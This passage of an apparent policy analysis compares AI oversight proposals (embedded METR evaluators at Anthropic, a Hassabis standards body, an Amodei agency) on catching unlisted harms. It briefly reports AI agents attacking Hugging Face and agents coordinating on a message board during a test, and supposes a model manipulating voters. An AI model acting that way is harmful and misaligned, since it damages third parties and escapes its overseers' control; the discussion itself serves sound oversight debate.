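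Embedded evaluators are the only one of the three already in use. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design partly because evaluators may also work with other companies.

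Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place supervisors inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies have given it free access to their models. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Zvi thinks the access so far falls short of the original promise.

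### Would any of them catch an unlisted harm?

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for risks nobody had identified. An outside judge might make up for this, but some of the three proposals would do so better than others.

Hassabis expects "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time". His standards body could respond to them fairly quickly, because it would update its tests perhaps every quarter without waiting for a new law. But nobody can write a test for a danger that no one suspects. The body would design its first tests in consultation with the companies, which have an interest in leaving out dangers that are expensive to address. Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests later, which would reduce the companies' influence.

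A review just before release would also miss harm that occurs earlier. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the standards body would never have reviewed it. Amodei's June proposal has a similar gap because the government's power would apply to deployment. His November outline partly closes this gap by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams.

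Amodei's agency would be the weakest of the three against an unlisted harm. If its testers found that a model was extraordinarily good at manipulating voters, they could report it, but the government could not block the release, because manipulation is not one of the four risks. Amodei limits the government's power in order to prevent political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the unexplained order against Fable 5 shows why a company would want such a limit. But in 2023 he opposed detailed laws because they might miss the most important risks, and a list of four risks written in 2026 might miss them too. A law could let the agency briefly delay a release over an unlisted danger, provided that the agency published its reasons and a court could review them.

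Embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing something unexpected, because they can look at incidents and training records as well as planned test results. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June 2026 and advised that the test could continue. An outsider with no interest in finishing the test might have objected. But evaluators could also have misread the messages, and they would have had no power to stop the test. Six people can examine only a small part of what a large company's models do. Without customer data, they would also struggle to detect a harm that develops gradually among users, such as dependence on a model's advice.

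Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a different approach, a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. A ban avoids the need to list the ways such a system might cause harm, but it requires a definition of superintelligence that a regulator can apply before a developer has built such a system. People would also lose any benefits the system might have brought. The ban would not protect against harms that no one has listed from less capable models, including those already on sale.
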